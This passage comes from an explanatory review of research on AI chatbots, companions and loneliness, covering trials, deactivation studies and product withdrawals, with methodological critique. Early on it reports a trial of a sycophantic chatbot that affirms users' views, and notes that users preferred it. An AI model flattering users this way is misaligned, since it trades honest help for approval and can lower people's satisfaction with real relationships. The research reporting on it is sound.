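A chatbot could also affect people by changing what they expect from friends. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. The trial randomly assigned each person to no AI or to one of three chatbots that ran on the same underlying model. One chatbot supported the user's views, one challenged them and one stayed neutral.

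People assigned to use a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery is most likely to matter there. The effects may therefore be larger than those of everyday use.

By the end, people who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one. They averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent just as much time with others, though, and felt no less understood by them. Both groups felt more understood by other people than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 points with the flattering chatbot, compared with 0.56 points with the neutral one.

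This looks like response shift, the change in standards that could make Anna rate the same social life lower. The shift would clearly be harmful if it led her to stop seeing her colleagues, but three weeks was too short to find out whether participants would eventually withdraw from their friends.

The group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, and the result on social satisfaction compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one. The difference may have arisen because the neutral chatbot made people more satisfied, while the flattering one had no effect. The measure was also exploratory, meaning the team planned to look at it but didn't make it a main test of the theory.

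Attrition also makes comparisons with the no-AI group harder. About 16% of people in the AI groups did not finish, compared with 10% of those without AI. This kind of unequal dropout, called differential attrition, can bias a trial even when the assignment was fair. If people left because they found the conversations upsetting, the remaining AI users would look better off than they should. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in attrition across conditions, but their published statistic fits a test of three groups, presumably the three with AI. The rates also aren't fully comparable, because finishing meant 12 conversations for some people and two surveys for others.

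In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots, and 55% preferred to continue with the flattering one. They tended to choose it because they felt understood rather than because its advice was more useful. People may therefore prefer a chatbot that leaves them slightly less content with their friends.

### Experiments that found benefits

The trials so far have found little effect on loneliness in either direction, but some experiments have found that AI companions reduce it. The best known are by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. One, cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, compared AI companions with YouTube and a human stranger. Another found reductions in loneliness over a week of use.

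These results don't necessarily contradict the null results from longer trials. A person who feels better right after each session could still score the same on a monthly questionnaire, and the UK trial found roughly this pattern for mood and health.

Therapy chatbots have produced stronger results. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver cognitive behavioral therapy. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The app prompted people to use it every day for four weeks, and they used it for an average of about six hours in total. Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks.

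Staff supervised the patients' use of Therabot. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times after inappropriate responses such as medical advice. The trial therefore shows the benefits of a supervised chatbot. It can't show how people would fare using a general-purpose assistant in the same way, without that protection.

A waiting list is also a weak control, because people on it know they aren't being treated, while people with Therabot have daily attention and a reason to expect improvement. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as they would a professional, and that trust may have helped whatever techniques it used. A second chatbot is a fairer control. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*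 (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone. With about 60 people per group, though, the pilot could detect only fairly large differences between the chatbots.

Heinz and colleagues call the second four weeks a follow-up phase, but only the daily prompts had stopped, and participants could still use Therabot throughout. The eight-week result is encouraging because it shows that people were still doing better while they had access, but it doesn't show whether they would stay better without it.

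Heinz told Valley News (2026) that some users had formed a bond with Therabot and seemed disappointed when the trial ended. His team now includes a formal hand-off at the end of each study. As of August 2026, Therabot was still available only to research participants, so disappointed users could not download it.

### Measurements after the conversations ended

For lasting effects, the date of the last measurement matters as much as the size of the trial.

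| Trial | People | Assigned use | Comparison | Length of use | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | ChatGPT, at least 5 minutes a day | Other modes and topics | 4 weeks | End of week 4 |
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated exposure | 2,028 | Steered chatbot, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Other doses, topics and memory settings | 4 weeks | Final session |
| Kirk and colleagues, single exposure | 1,506 | Steered chatbot, one session of 30–40 minutes | Other doses, topics and memory settings | One session | 5 weeks later |
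| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Replika, at least 10 minutes a day | Word games | 3 weeks | 4 weeks after use ended |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 conversations about personal matters | Neutral or challenging chatbot, or no AI | 3 weeks | End of week 3 |
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 | Therabot, with daily prompts for the first 4 weeks | Waiting list | 8 weeks | Week 8, with access continuing |

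Only two of the six trials measured anything after the assigned use ended. In the single-exposure trial, 86.5% of participants answered questions again a month later, with no further sessions in between. The exposure had no detectable effect on their emotional health, social health or wish for AI companionship. This is good evidence that one ordinary conversation of this kind doesn't change people much on average, as would be expected. The result can't be extended to a month of daily conversations or to one very intense scene.

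The Replika trial came closer to testing a lasting effect. Its final survey asked about social health and the desire for company, and 51 of the 65 Replika users who answered it had not used the app since the trial. But from that survey, the paper reports only how many people had continued using the app. Comparing the groups' social health at that point would have provided one of the few randomized tests of the lasting effects of using a companion for several weeks.

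The remaining four trials measured people while they were still using AI or just as they finished. Ibrahim and colleagues write that sycophancy "can have lasting effects even on the median user", but they didn't ask participants how satisfied they were a month after the last conversation. Expectations that changed over three weeks might return to where they were within another three. The same uncertainty applies to benefits, so Therabot's patients might keep their gains, as people often do after learning to manage their anxiety, or they might relapse without the app.

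A later survey would have cost little compared with the trials. Kirk and colleagues had 1,820 people who completed the final session, and even if a third of them had ignored an email three months later, more than 1,200 would have answered. One complication is that, when the study ended, the team explained its aims to participants and gave them material about relationships with AI, which may have weakened any attachment. But people at every dose received the same explanation, so any difference between the doses three months later would have lasted despite it.

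## Studies of people who lose or give up AI

Most participants in the trials had not been looking for a chatbot, and they used one for a few weeks at most. Other researchers study people who already use AI, measuring what happens when they stop, either because the researchers pay them to or because a company changes its product. These users have had months or years to build habits around AI, so its effects have had time to develop.

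### What stopping can reveal

In a deactivation study, researchers randomly assign some existing users to stop using a technology for a time. Comparing them with those who continue shows how continued use affects people who chose the technology themselves. It also tests whether an effect reverses. If users become less lonely within two weeks of stopping, at least part of their loneliness depended on continued use.

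Stopping use of an AI companion does not necessarily undo the effects of having used it. Anna, the invented companion user, spent five months of evenings with an app when she could have been getting to know her colleagues. Deleting the app would not give her those friendships. A deactivation study of many people like her might find no improvement after two weeks. It would find the same if the companion had never affected them, so a null result can't distinguish a harmless product from one whose harm lasts.

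### Two weeks without ChatGPT

The most informative experiment of this kind is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, from November 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people, the control group). Having the control group also give up AI briefly makes the two groups' experiences more alike, so fewer people should guess what the researchers hope to find or drop out because their task was less interesting.

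A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services. The team also checked each participant's ChatGPT history, which covers every device, for messages sent during the break. If someone used a different chatbot on a phone, the team would learn of it only if the person admitted it. Among those who completed the main study's final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied.

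During the study, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about 0.01 to 0.19. On Anna's loneliness scale, where the standard deviation is 20, the effect would be 2 points out of 100. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Their emotional state, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly relative to the control group.

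The team attributes the result to AI displacing small everyday exchanges. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. But only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned this, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those giving up AI may have expected to see more of their friends, and made more effort to do so or remembered the two weeks as more sociable than they were.

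Everyone in the study had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. About 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of conversation topics involved relationships or personal reflection. The results therefore may not apply to someone who talks to an AI partner every night, who could benefit far more from a break than these users did, or be much more upset by it.

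### Whether the effect persisted

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 participants answered another survey. The two-week group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group (interval about 0.03 to 0.30). The increase from 0.10 to 0.16 is well within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that the benefit grew.

The paper describes this effect as persisting after participants resumed using AI, but the two-week group still reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time with AI than the control group. The later difference in loneliness may therefore come from this lower use, and could disappear once participants return to their old habits. Alternatively, the break may have started something that continues regardless of AI use, such as a weekly lunch with a colleague.

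Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent. People may have overestimated how much they had cut back. But the estimates from these records are too imprecise to rule out a reduction as large as people reported, and the records omit other AI services.

The difference at follow-up, if real, is a lasting effect of taking a break and doesn't show that using AI has a lasting effect on people who quit. The fall in loneliness during the first two weeks suggests that, for these users, at least some of AI's effect on loneliness was reversible. To test persistence, researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of the two-week group to return to their previous level of use, then survey everyone a few months later. If the half who returned were still less lonely than the original control group, continued lower use could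 not be the reason.

People with older ChatGPT accounts had larger reductions in loneliness, while usual daily time on ChatGPT made no difference. This fits the idea that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. However, account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from other users in many ways.

### How unequal dropout could bias the result

At the two-week follow-up, 233 of the 306 people in the two-week group answered (76%), compared with 209 of the 319 controls (66%). The two-week group had the harder task but the higher response rate, probably because full compliance earned them an $80 bonus, while the controls earned $5.71 for their single day.

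Unequal dropout biases the result only if it is related to the outcome, and the bias could go in either direction. If lonely controls lost interest and left, the remaining controls would be less lonely on average than the full group, and the study would understate the benefit of giving up AI. If busy, sociable controls left instead, the remaining controls would be lonelier, and the study would overstate the benefit.

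A rough calculation shows how strong the second kind of bias would have to be. Had the two-week group answered at the controls' rate, about 200 of them would have replied instead of 233. The other 33 are "extra" respondents, who make up about 14% of the group. Suppose the break had no effect and the remaining 200 were just as lonely as the controls who answered. For the extra respondents to produce the whole difference, they would have to be less lonely than the rest by:

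0.16 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 1.14 standard deviations

That is about 23 points on Anna's scale, which is implausibly large. The team also adjusted for loneliness at the start, so the extra respondents would have to be much less lonely than their own starting scores predicted, which is even less plausible. But a gap half that size would still account for half the effect. Unequal dropout is unlikely to explain the entire result, but it could easily have exaggerated it.

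The calculation assumes that the other 200 people are comparable to the controls who answered. Equal response rates would not guarantee this. For example, the most miserable people may have dropped out of one group and the busiest people out of the other. For the end of the two-week break, when the response rates were 86% and 74%, the team also gave more weight to respondents who resembled the people who had dropped out, and got similar results. That method corrects only for characteristics the researchers measured.

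### Comparing changes between groups

Researchers would find it hard to justify permanently taking an AI companion away from someone attached to it, but companies do this quite often. A sudden product change can serve as a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control affects some people and not others. The change doesn't affect people at random, so the groups may differ from the start. Researchers commonly deal with this by using difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed.

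Suppose one companion app removes its romantic features in March and a rival app does not. Researchers survey users of both apps in February and the same users again in April.

| Group | Average loneliness in February | In April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the app that changed | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Users of the rival app | 44 | 47 | +3 |

The estimated effect of the change is (58 − 50) − (47 − 44) = 5 points. A before-and-after comparison would have given 8 points, and a comparison of the two apps in April would have given 11.

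The two groups don't need to start at the same level, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that loneliness in the first group would also have risen by 3 points without the product change. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether loneliness in the two groups moved together in earlier months. If it did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven. If many of the first app's users were students facing exams in April, the group's loneliness might have risen by 6 points anyway, and the true effect would be only 2 points.

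### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play worldwide, and companions that had flirted with users began replying "let's change the subject."

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities about the app. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal. It had fallen by 1 point over the same dates in 2022, so the difference-in-differences is 12 points. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%).

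The comparison with 2022 accounts for seasonal changes in mood, but not for other events in February 2023, such as the news of the Italian order. The team also compared the removal with an ordinary Replika update in June 2023, after which negative posts became less common. This makes it unlikely that just any update would have caused the same reaction.

A bigger problem is that the people posting may have changed. Posts quadrupled from 93 to 374 a day, and some users may have posted for the first time because they were upset. The share of distressed posts would then rise even if the average user felt no worse. Keyword searches are also imprecise. When team members read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, and 32 blamed changes in Replika.

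Negative posts remained more common for almost a month, until the data ended. On March 24, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their original companions. Another month of data might have shown whether the distress ended after that.

De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 320 users of AI companions to imagine different versions of an update. Expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 if the companion turned cold, 39 if it turned cold but users could restore the old version, and 8 if nothing changed and the company offered no option to revert. The results show that people expect the option to restore the old version to soften the loss, but the experiment didn't test how they would feel after a real update, or for how long.

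### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

In October 2025, after several lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It first limited these users to two hours of chat a day, and the full ban took effect on November 25. A bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that the loss might put some young people at risk of self-harm and asked the state to issue a public service announcement, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*.

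That warning was a prediction that research has not yet tested well. Namvarpour and colleagues collected Reddit posts in which users, probably teenagers, reacted to age restrictions. Some objected that they had used companions for comfort and creativity, not sex, and one stopped using a platform because it required face verification. The posts describe what users felt they had lost, but they do not include measurements of the same users before and after the ban, or a comparison group.

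The age limit offers a fairly good comparison. Researchers could have surveyed 17-year-olds, who lost access, and 18-year-olds, who kept it, in October 2025 and again several months later. The groups are close enough in age that parallel trends are plausible, though starting university or a job could still affect them differently. Evasion would also weaken the comparison. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that users can easily sign up with a false age and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. If half of the 17-year-olds kept chatting, the difference between the age groups would understate the effect on those who stopped.

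Adult users may also lose their characters. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. In December, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) reported a sale to a little-known company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The bid for the consumer service was more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Adults are due to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer.

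As of December 5, 2026, the sale still needed court approval. A hearing was set for December 7 and 8, and the sale was expected to close around the end of the month. This gives researchers a rare chance to survey users before a possible disruption, so they would have baseline scores if the new owner changes the characters or the deal falls through.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. Most users lost access to the older model, but after protests OpenAI restored it within days as an option for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

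Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language X posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so the percentages don't represent GPT-4o's users in general. Lai had no posts from before the change and no comparison group, and posts written to persuade a company may exaggerate distress.

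Users who complained that the newer models were cold may have missed a familiar companion more than they missed greater empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* tested the models themselves and found no difference in empathy scores between GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models. The test could also have failed to measure what users valued, such as humor or remembering small details.

GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026 would have been a better natural experiment in one respect, because OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice and researchers could have surveyed people while they still had access. But the notice also gave users time to prepare. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who were trying to recreate the model for themselves. Anyone who succeeded may have kept the relationship despite losing the official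 version.

### Nineteen disruptions analyzed together

If a study covers only one product change, something else that happened at the same time may have upset people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by combining data from 19 disruptions to AI companions. It analyzes about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. The method, an interrupted time series, uses the earlier trend to predict what would have happened without the disruption, then estimates how far the actual posts departed from that prediction. The prediction also draws on trends in three unrelated communities, which discuss movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

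After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would do so afterward. The interval for suicidal expression ranges from a decrease of about 1% to an increase of 25%, so an average increase is probable but not certain. Changes that removed or restricted a way of relating to the companion had larger effects on suicidal expression, loneliness, depression and stress.

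The best estimate is that the rise in stress shrank by about 0.4% a day. At that rate it would disappear after roughly two weeks, which is when the data end. The results are therefore good evidence of short-term distress in these communities but almost no evidence of whether it lasts.

They probably also overstate how disruptive a typical product change is, because Do and colleagues included only changes that users had visibly objected to or that cut off access completely. Like the Replika study, theirs measured communities, not individuals, so part of the increase may be due to different people posting. An automated classifier might also mistake a dramatic complaint about a "dead" companion for a sign of suicidal thoughts.

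### Grief at the loss and harm from use

A user's grief over losing an AI companion doesn't show that the companion harmed them, because people also grieve for relationships that were good for them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, separation distress grew over a month, although the emotional health of people who used relationship-seeking chatbots was no different from that of people who used distant ones.

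The recently widowed version of Anna has a loneliness score of 65 with the companion and would have scored 75 without it. If the company shuts the companion down, her score might jump to 80 for a month and then settle at 75. A study of the shutdown would correctly find that it hurt her. But it would be wrong to conclude that she should never have used the companion, which made her less lonely for as long as she had it. The original Anna could delete her app without distress even though it had left her lonelier, so a painless ending doesn't show that use was harmless.

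Still, the risk of loss is a drawback of using a companion that a company can withdraw. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats this vulnerability as a potentially harmful trait, separate from others such as the lack of a natural end to the relationship. Harm from use and harm from loss call for different remedies. People harmed by use may need help to cut down, while companies could reduce the harm of an ending by giving notice, letting users export their conversations or keeping an old model available for a while. Researchers who lend participants a companion and then take it away may cause the same grief, and participants need to know this before they agree to take part.

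Some evidence suggests that gentler endings are easier on users, but it is not conclusive. Do and colleagues found that loneliness rose more after disruptions in which the company offered no practical help with the transition. But few of the disruptions included such help, and companies that offer it may also differ in other ways. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that users who had ended the relationship themselves had more closure, though they may already have been ready to leave.

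## Following people who choose AI companions

Someone who chooses to spend an hour every evening with an AI partner may respond quite differently from a paid volunteer in a trial, and researchers can't randomly assign people to want such a relationship. They can repeatedly survey people who already have one, but those people's reasons for starting may also affect how they are doing a year later.

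### Loneliness as a cause and a result of use

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a man whose girlfriend had died describes choosing a celebrity character on Character.AI as his new girlfriend, partly because she was as positive as his late partner had been. He would probably score as lonelier in a survey than people who don't use companions, but his loss came before the chatbot. Researchers call it reverse causation when a supposed outcome, such as loneliness, leads to the exposure, such as chatbot use.

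Loneliness can lead someone to use an AI companion, and using it can also make them lonelier. A man might turn to a companion because he is lonely, then turn down invitations because he has the companion. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* sets out two accounts of what happens after someone starts using a chatbot. In the compensation account, the chatbot makes up for support the person lacks, so they become less lonely, while in the displacement account it replaces contact with other people, so they become lonelier. Users could be lonelier than non-users at any given moment under either account, so researchers need to survey the same people repeatedly to tell the two apart.

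### Four surveys in four countries

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, given four months apart, and 979 answered all four. At each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people were probably not companion users in any strong sense.

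Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

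In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to reshape in a few months, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. That is plausible, but the result for isolation could also be a chance finding, since it appeared on only one of the two measures. A single question is also a noisy measure, which makes it harder to adjust fully for how lonely someone already was. The lack of a significant result on the broader measure doesn't show that chatbots leave social connection unchanged. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

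### How a cross-lagged model works

Researchers often test both directions together with a cross-lagged model. Let L be loneliness and C be companion use, with 1 and 2 marking the first and second surveys:

L₂ = a·L₁ + b·C₁ + error

C₂ = c·C₁ + d·L₁ + error

The coefficients a and c measure how far loneliness and use, respectively, carry over from one survey to the next. The coefficient b measures whether people who used a companion more at the first survey were lonelier at the second than others who started out equally lonely, and d measures whether people who were lonelier at the first survey used a companion more at the second than others who started with the same level of use. Folk and Dunn's results correspond to a positive b and a positive d for emotional isolation, but only to a clearly positive d for the broader measure.

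The model adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't rule out reverse causation, because one survey gives only a rough idea of how lonely someone usually is. People who are usually lonelier than their first score suggests can be more likely to choose a companion, and they would tend to score as lonelier later even if the companion had no effect.

### An apparent harm from selection alone

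Suppose an AI companion has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Of 1,000 people, half are usually lonely and average 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale, while the other half average 40. In any survey, each person is equally likely to score 10 points above or below their own average. Forty percent of the usually lonely people use the companion, compared with 10% of the others.

Users' loneliness scores average 56 and non-users' average 48, as we would expect if lonely people are more likely to use companions. To account for this, a researcher compares only people who scored exactly 50 at the start.

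| People who scored 50 at the start | Usually lonely | Usually not lonely | Average a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 users | 100 | 25 | 56 |
| 375 non-users | 150 | 225 | 48 |

Among people who started at 50, users seem to have become 6 points lonelier and non-users 2 points less lonely, so a product that does nothing appears to cause 8 points of harm. Usually lonely people score 50 on a good day, while others score 50 on a bad day. By the next survey, people are on average back at their usual level, and most of these users are usually lonely. Users and non-users who started at 70 or 30 show no difference, so the apparent harm averaged over all users is 4 points. A cross-lagged model fitted to these 1,000 people would also give a positive b.

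### Separating stable differences from change

One solution is to compare people with themselves. Researchers can split each score into parts:

Lᵢₜ = mₜ + uᵢ + lᵢₜ

Here Lᵢₜ is person i's loneliness at survey t, mₜ is everyone's average at that survey, uᵢ is how far the person usually is from the average, and lᵢₜ is how far they are from their own usual level at that survey. The model splits companion use in the same way and applies the cross-lagged equations only to the temporary parts. The coefficient b now describes whether someone who uses a companion more than usual is lonelier than usual at the next survey. In the invented example, b would be zero.

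Two surveys are too few for this. If a woman scores 50 and then 60, she may have become lonelier or may have gone back to normal, and nothing in the data can distinguish the two. The same problem shows up when we count. Two surveys of loneliness and use produce four sets of scores, which have 4 variances and 6 covariances (measures of how each pair of scores varies together), or 10 numbers in all. The model has to estimate 13:

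- 3 for the stable differences in loneliness and use and the link between them
- 3 for the temporary deviations at the first survey
- 4 for a, b, c and d
- 3 for the errors at the second survey

A third survey raises the available numbers to 21 and the required numbers to 20, so three surveys are just enough. Folk and Dunn's four surveys are therefore an advantage.

Comparing people with themselves doesn't rule out other causes. A breakup, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more interested in an AI companion. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events. According to Hedrih, these events did not predict more chatbot use, so they are a less likely explanation. Surveys four months apart will also mostly miss short effects, such as a companion making people lonelier for a week.

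The separation can also hide lasting effects. If a man has used a companion for three years and it has left him permanently lonelier, that loneliness counts as part of his usual level, and the model removes it along with everything else that makes him different from other people.

### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. It measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. It measured engagement by how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed about themselves.

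People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still use them intensively a year later. They also used chatbots more for companionship, disclosed more and were less likely to have quit. But early engagement did not directly predict later well-being. After adjusting for starting well-being and engagement at follow-up, the coefficient for early intensity was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06).

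The team instead found an indirect association, which they calculated by multiplying two links. People who were one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start were 0.42 above average a year later. Each standard deviation of intensity at follow-up went with well-being that was 0.08 lower. The indirect association is therefore:

0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03 standard deviations

On a scale like Anna's, that is less than one point out of 100. The results were similar for self-disclosure, and for companionship when the team judged it from people's descriptions of their chatbots. When the team judged companionship from people's stated purposes instead, the indirect association was not significant.

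Time with other people may account for part of the link between more intensive chatbot use and lower well-being. Those who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person, by 0.17 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of time in person went with well-being that was 0.14 higher. Multiplying these gives an indirect association of about −0.02. A direct association of −0.06 remained after the team allowed for time in person, though it was no longer statistically significant. Time in person therefore accounts for less than a third of the total, which doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that lower in-person interaction is the main explanation for the lower well-being.

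### Why the order of events remains unsettled

Zhang and colleagues asked people how much time they spent with others in person only at follow-up, in the same questionnaire as well-being. According to the displacement account, chatbots took up people's time, so they saw less of others and became unhappier. But someone who becomes depressed during the year may stop going out and talk to chatbots instead, and someone who loses a job may lose contact with colleagues, have less money and become unhappier at the same time. All three explanations would produce the same negative correlations at follow-up, and multiplying the links cannot show which one is true. The team also couldn't adjust for how much time people had spent with others a year earlier.

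Engagement at follow-up has the same weakness because it also comes from the final questionnaire. The team tried to address this by blending each person's first and last scores to simulate their chatbot use between the surveys. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the first score was given more weight. A blend of two known scores can't add information about the months between them. We would also expect this weakening if people simply use chatbots more while they are unhappy.

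Researchers could survey people in January, May and September, asking each time about chatbot use, time with other people and well-being. They could then examine how chatbot use in January relates to time with other people in May and well-being in September. This would still not be a randomized trial, but it would measure the supposed cause before the supposed effect.

One clear strength of the study is that its main analysis included people who had stopped using chatbots. They made up 108 of the 439 people who returned, and the team set their engagement to zero. A survey of current users would have missed them, as the survey of virtual reality users missed people who had sold their headsets. These 108 people could also show whether any effect outlasts use, but the main analysis pools them with current users and a second analysis leaves them out, so neither analysis tests this.

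### What losing 63% of participants could do

The study lost 743 of its 1,182 participants, mostly because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific and the team could not contact them. Of the roughly 478 people who could still be contacted, about 92% answered.

This loss of participants makes simple comparisons between the surveys misleading, because people with lower well-being were more likely to return. People who started one standard deviation higher in well-being had about 27% lower odds of returning. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 at the first survey to 4.41 at the second, a year later, but at least some of that decline reflects who returned.

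Attrition can also create a link between two unrelated things. People who used chatbots less intensively were also more likely to return. Suppose that a year later there are 400 people, split equally among four groups, and that heavy use has no connection with how anyone is doing.

| Group at follow-up | People | Number who answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, doing well | 100 | 20 |
| Heavy use, doing badly | 100 | 40 |
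| Light use, doing well | 100 | 40 |
| Light use, doing badly | 100 | 60 |

Among those who answer, 33% of heavy users (20 of 60) are doing well, compared with 40% of light users (40 of 100). Heavy use now appears harmful because heavy users who are doing well are the least likely to answer.

The real study is less prone to bias than this example, because its models adjust for well-being and engagement at the start. Its results would still be biased if what happened during the year affected who returned. The bias could also go in the other direction, if the people whom chatbots harmed most had stopped doing many things, including answering surveys.

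The team also used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the main model accordingly. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The strongest predictor of returning was how many tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific. That is a sensible choice, but people who complete many online tasks may also spend more time alone, which would weaken the correction.

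### Disclosure and well-being

Much of the same team had already studied Character.AI users at a single point in time. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. It had the same entry conditions and pay as the year-long study, and its participants were almost identical in age, gender and experience with the platform. The two samples probably overlap heavily, so the studies do not independently confirm each other.

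Only 11.8% of participants, or about 133 people, named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who named companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than other users with the same intensity of use, apparently on the original seven-point scale. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship.

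More intensive use went with higher well-being overall, but among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, intensity had almost no relationship with well-being (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The paper correctly describes the negative association between companionship use and well-being as stronger at higher intensity. The gap widens because other users have higher well-being at higher intensity, while companionship users have about the same.

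Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, each standard deviation of willingness to self-disclose went with well-being about 0.30 points lower (0.08 − 0.38), while among other users it went with slightly higher well-being. This result is striking if it holds up, because telling friends about personal matters usually goes with better well-being, but it rests on about 133 people. The difference was much smaller and not statistically significant when the team identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, which covered far more users.

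Reverse causation is a serious possibility. Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, about 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People who are suicidal have more distress to disclose, regardless of how the chatbot affects them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causation. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) less carefully reports that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, although nobody in the study answered the questions both before and after opening up.

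Other observational research has found the opposite. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. Selection could explain that result too, for example if lonely people who try a companion already have more energy than those who don't.

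### Replika users before and after their first post

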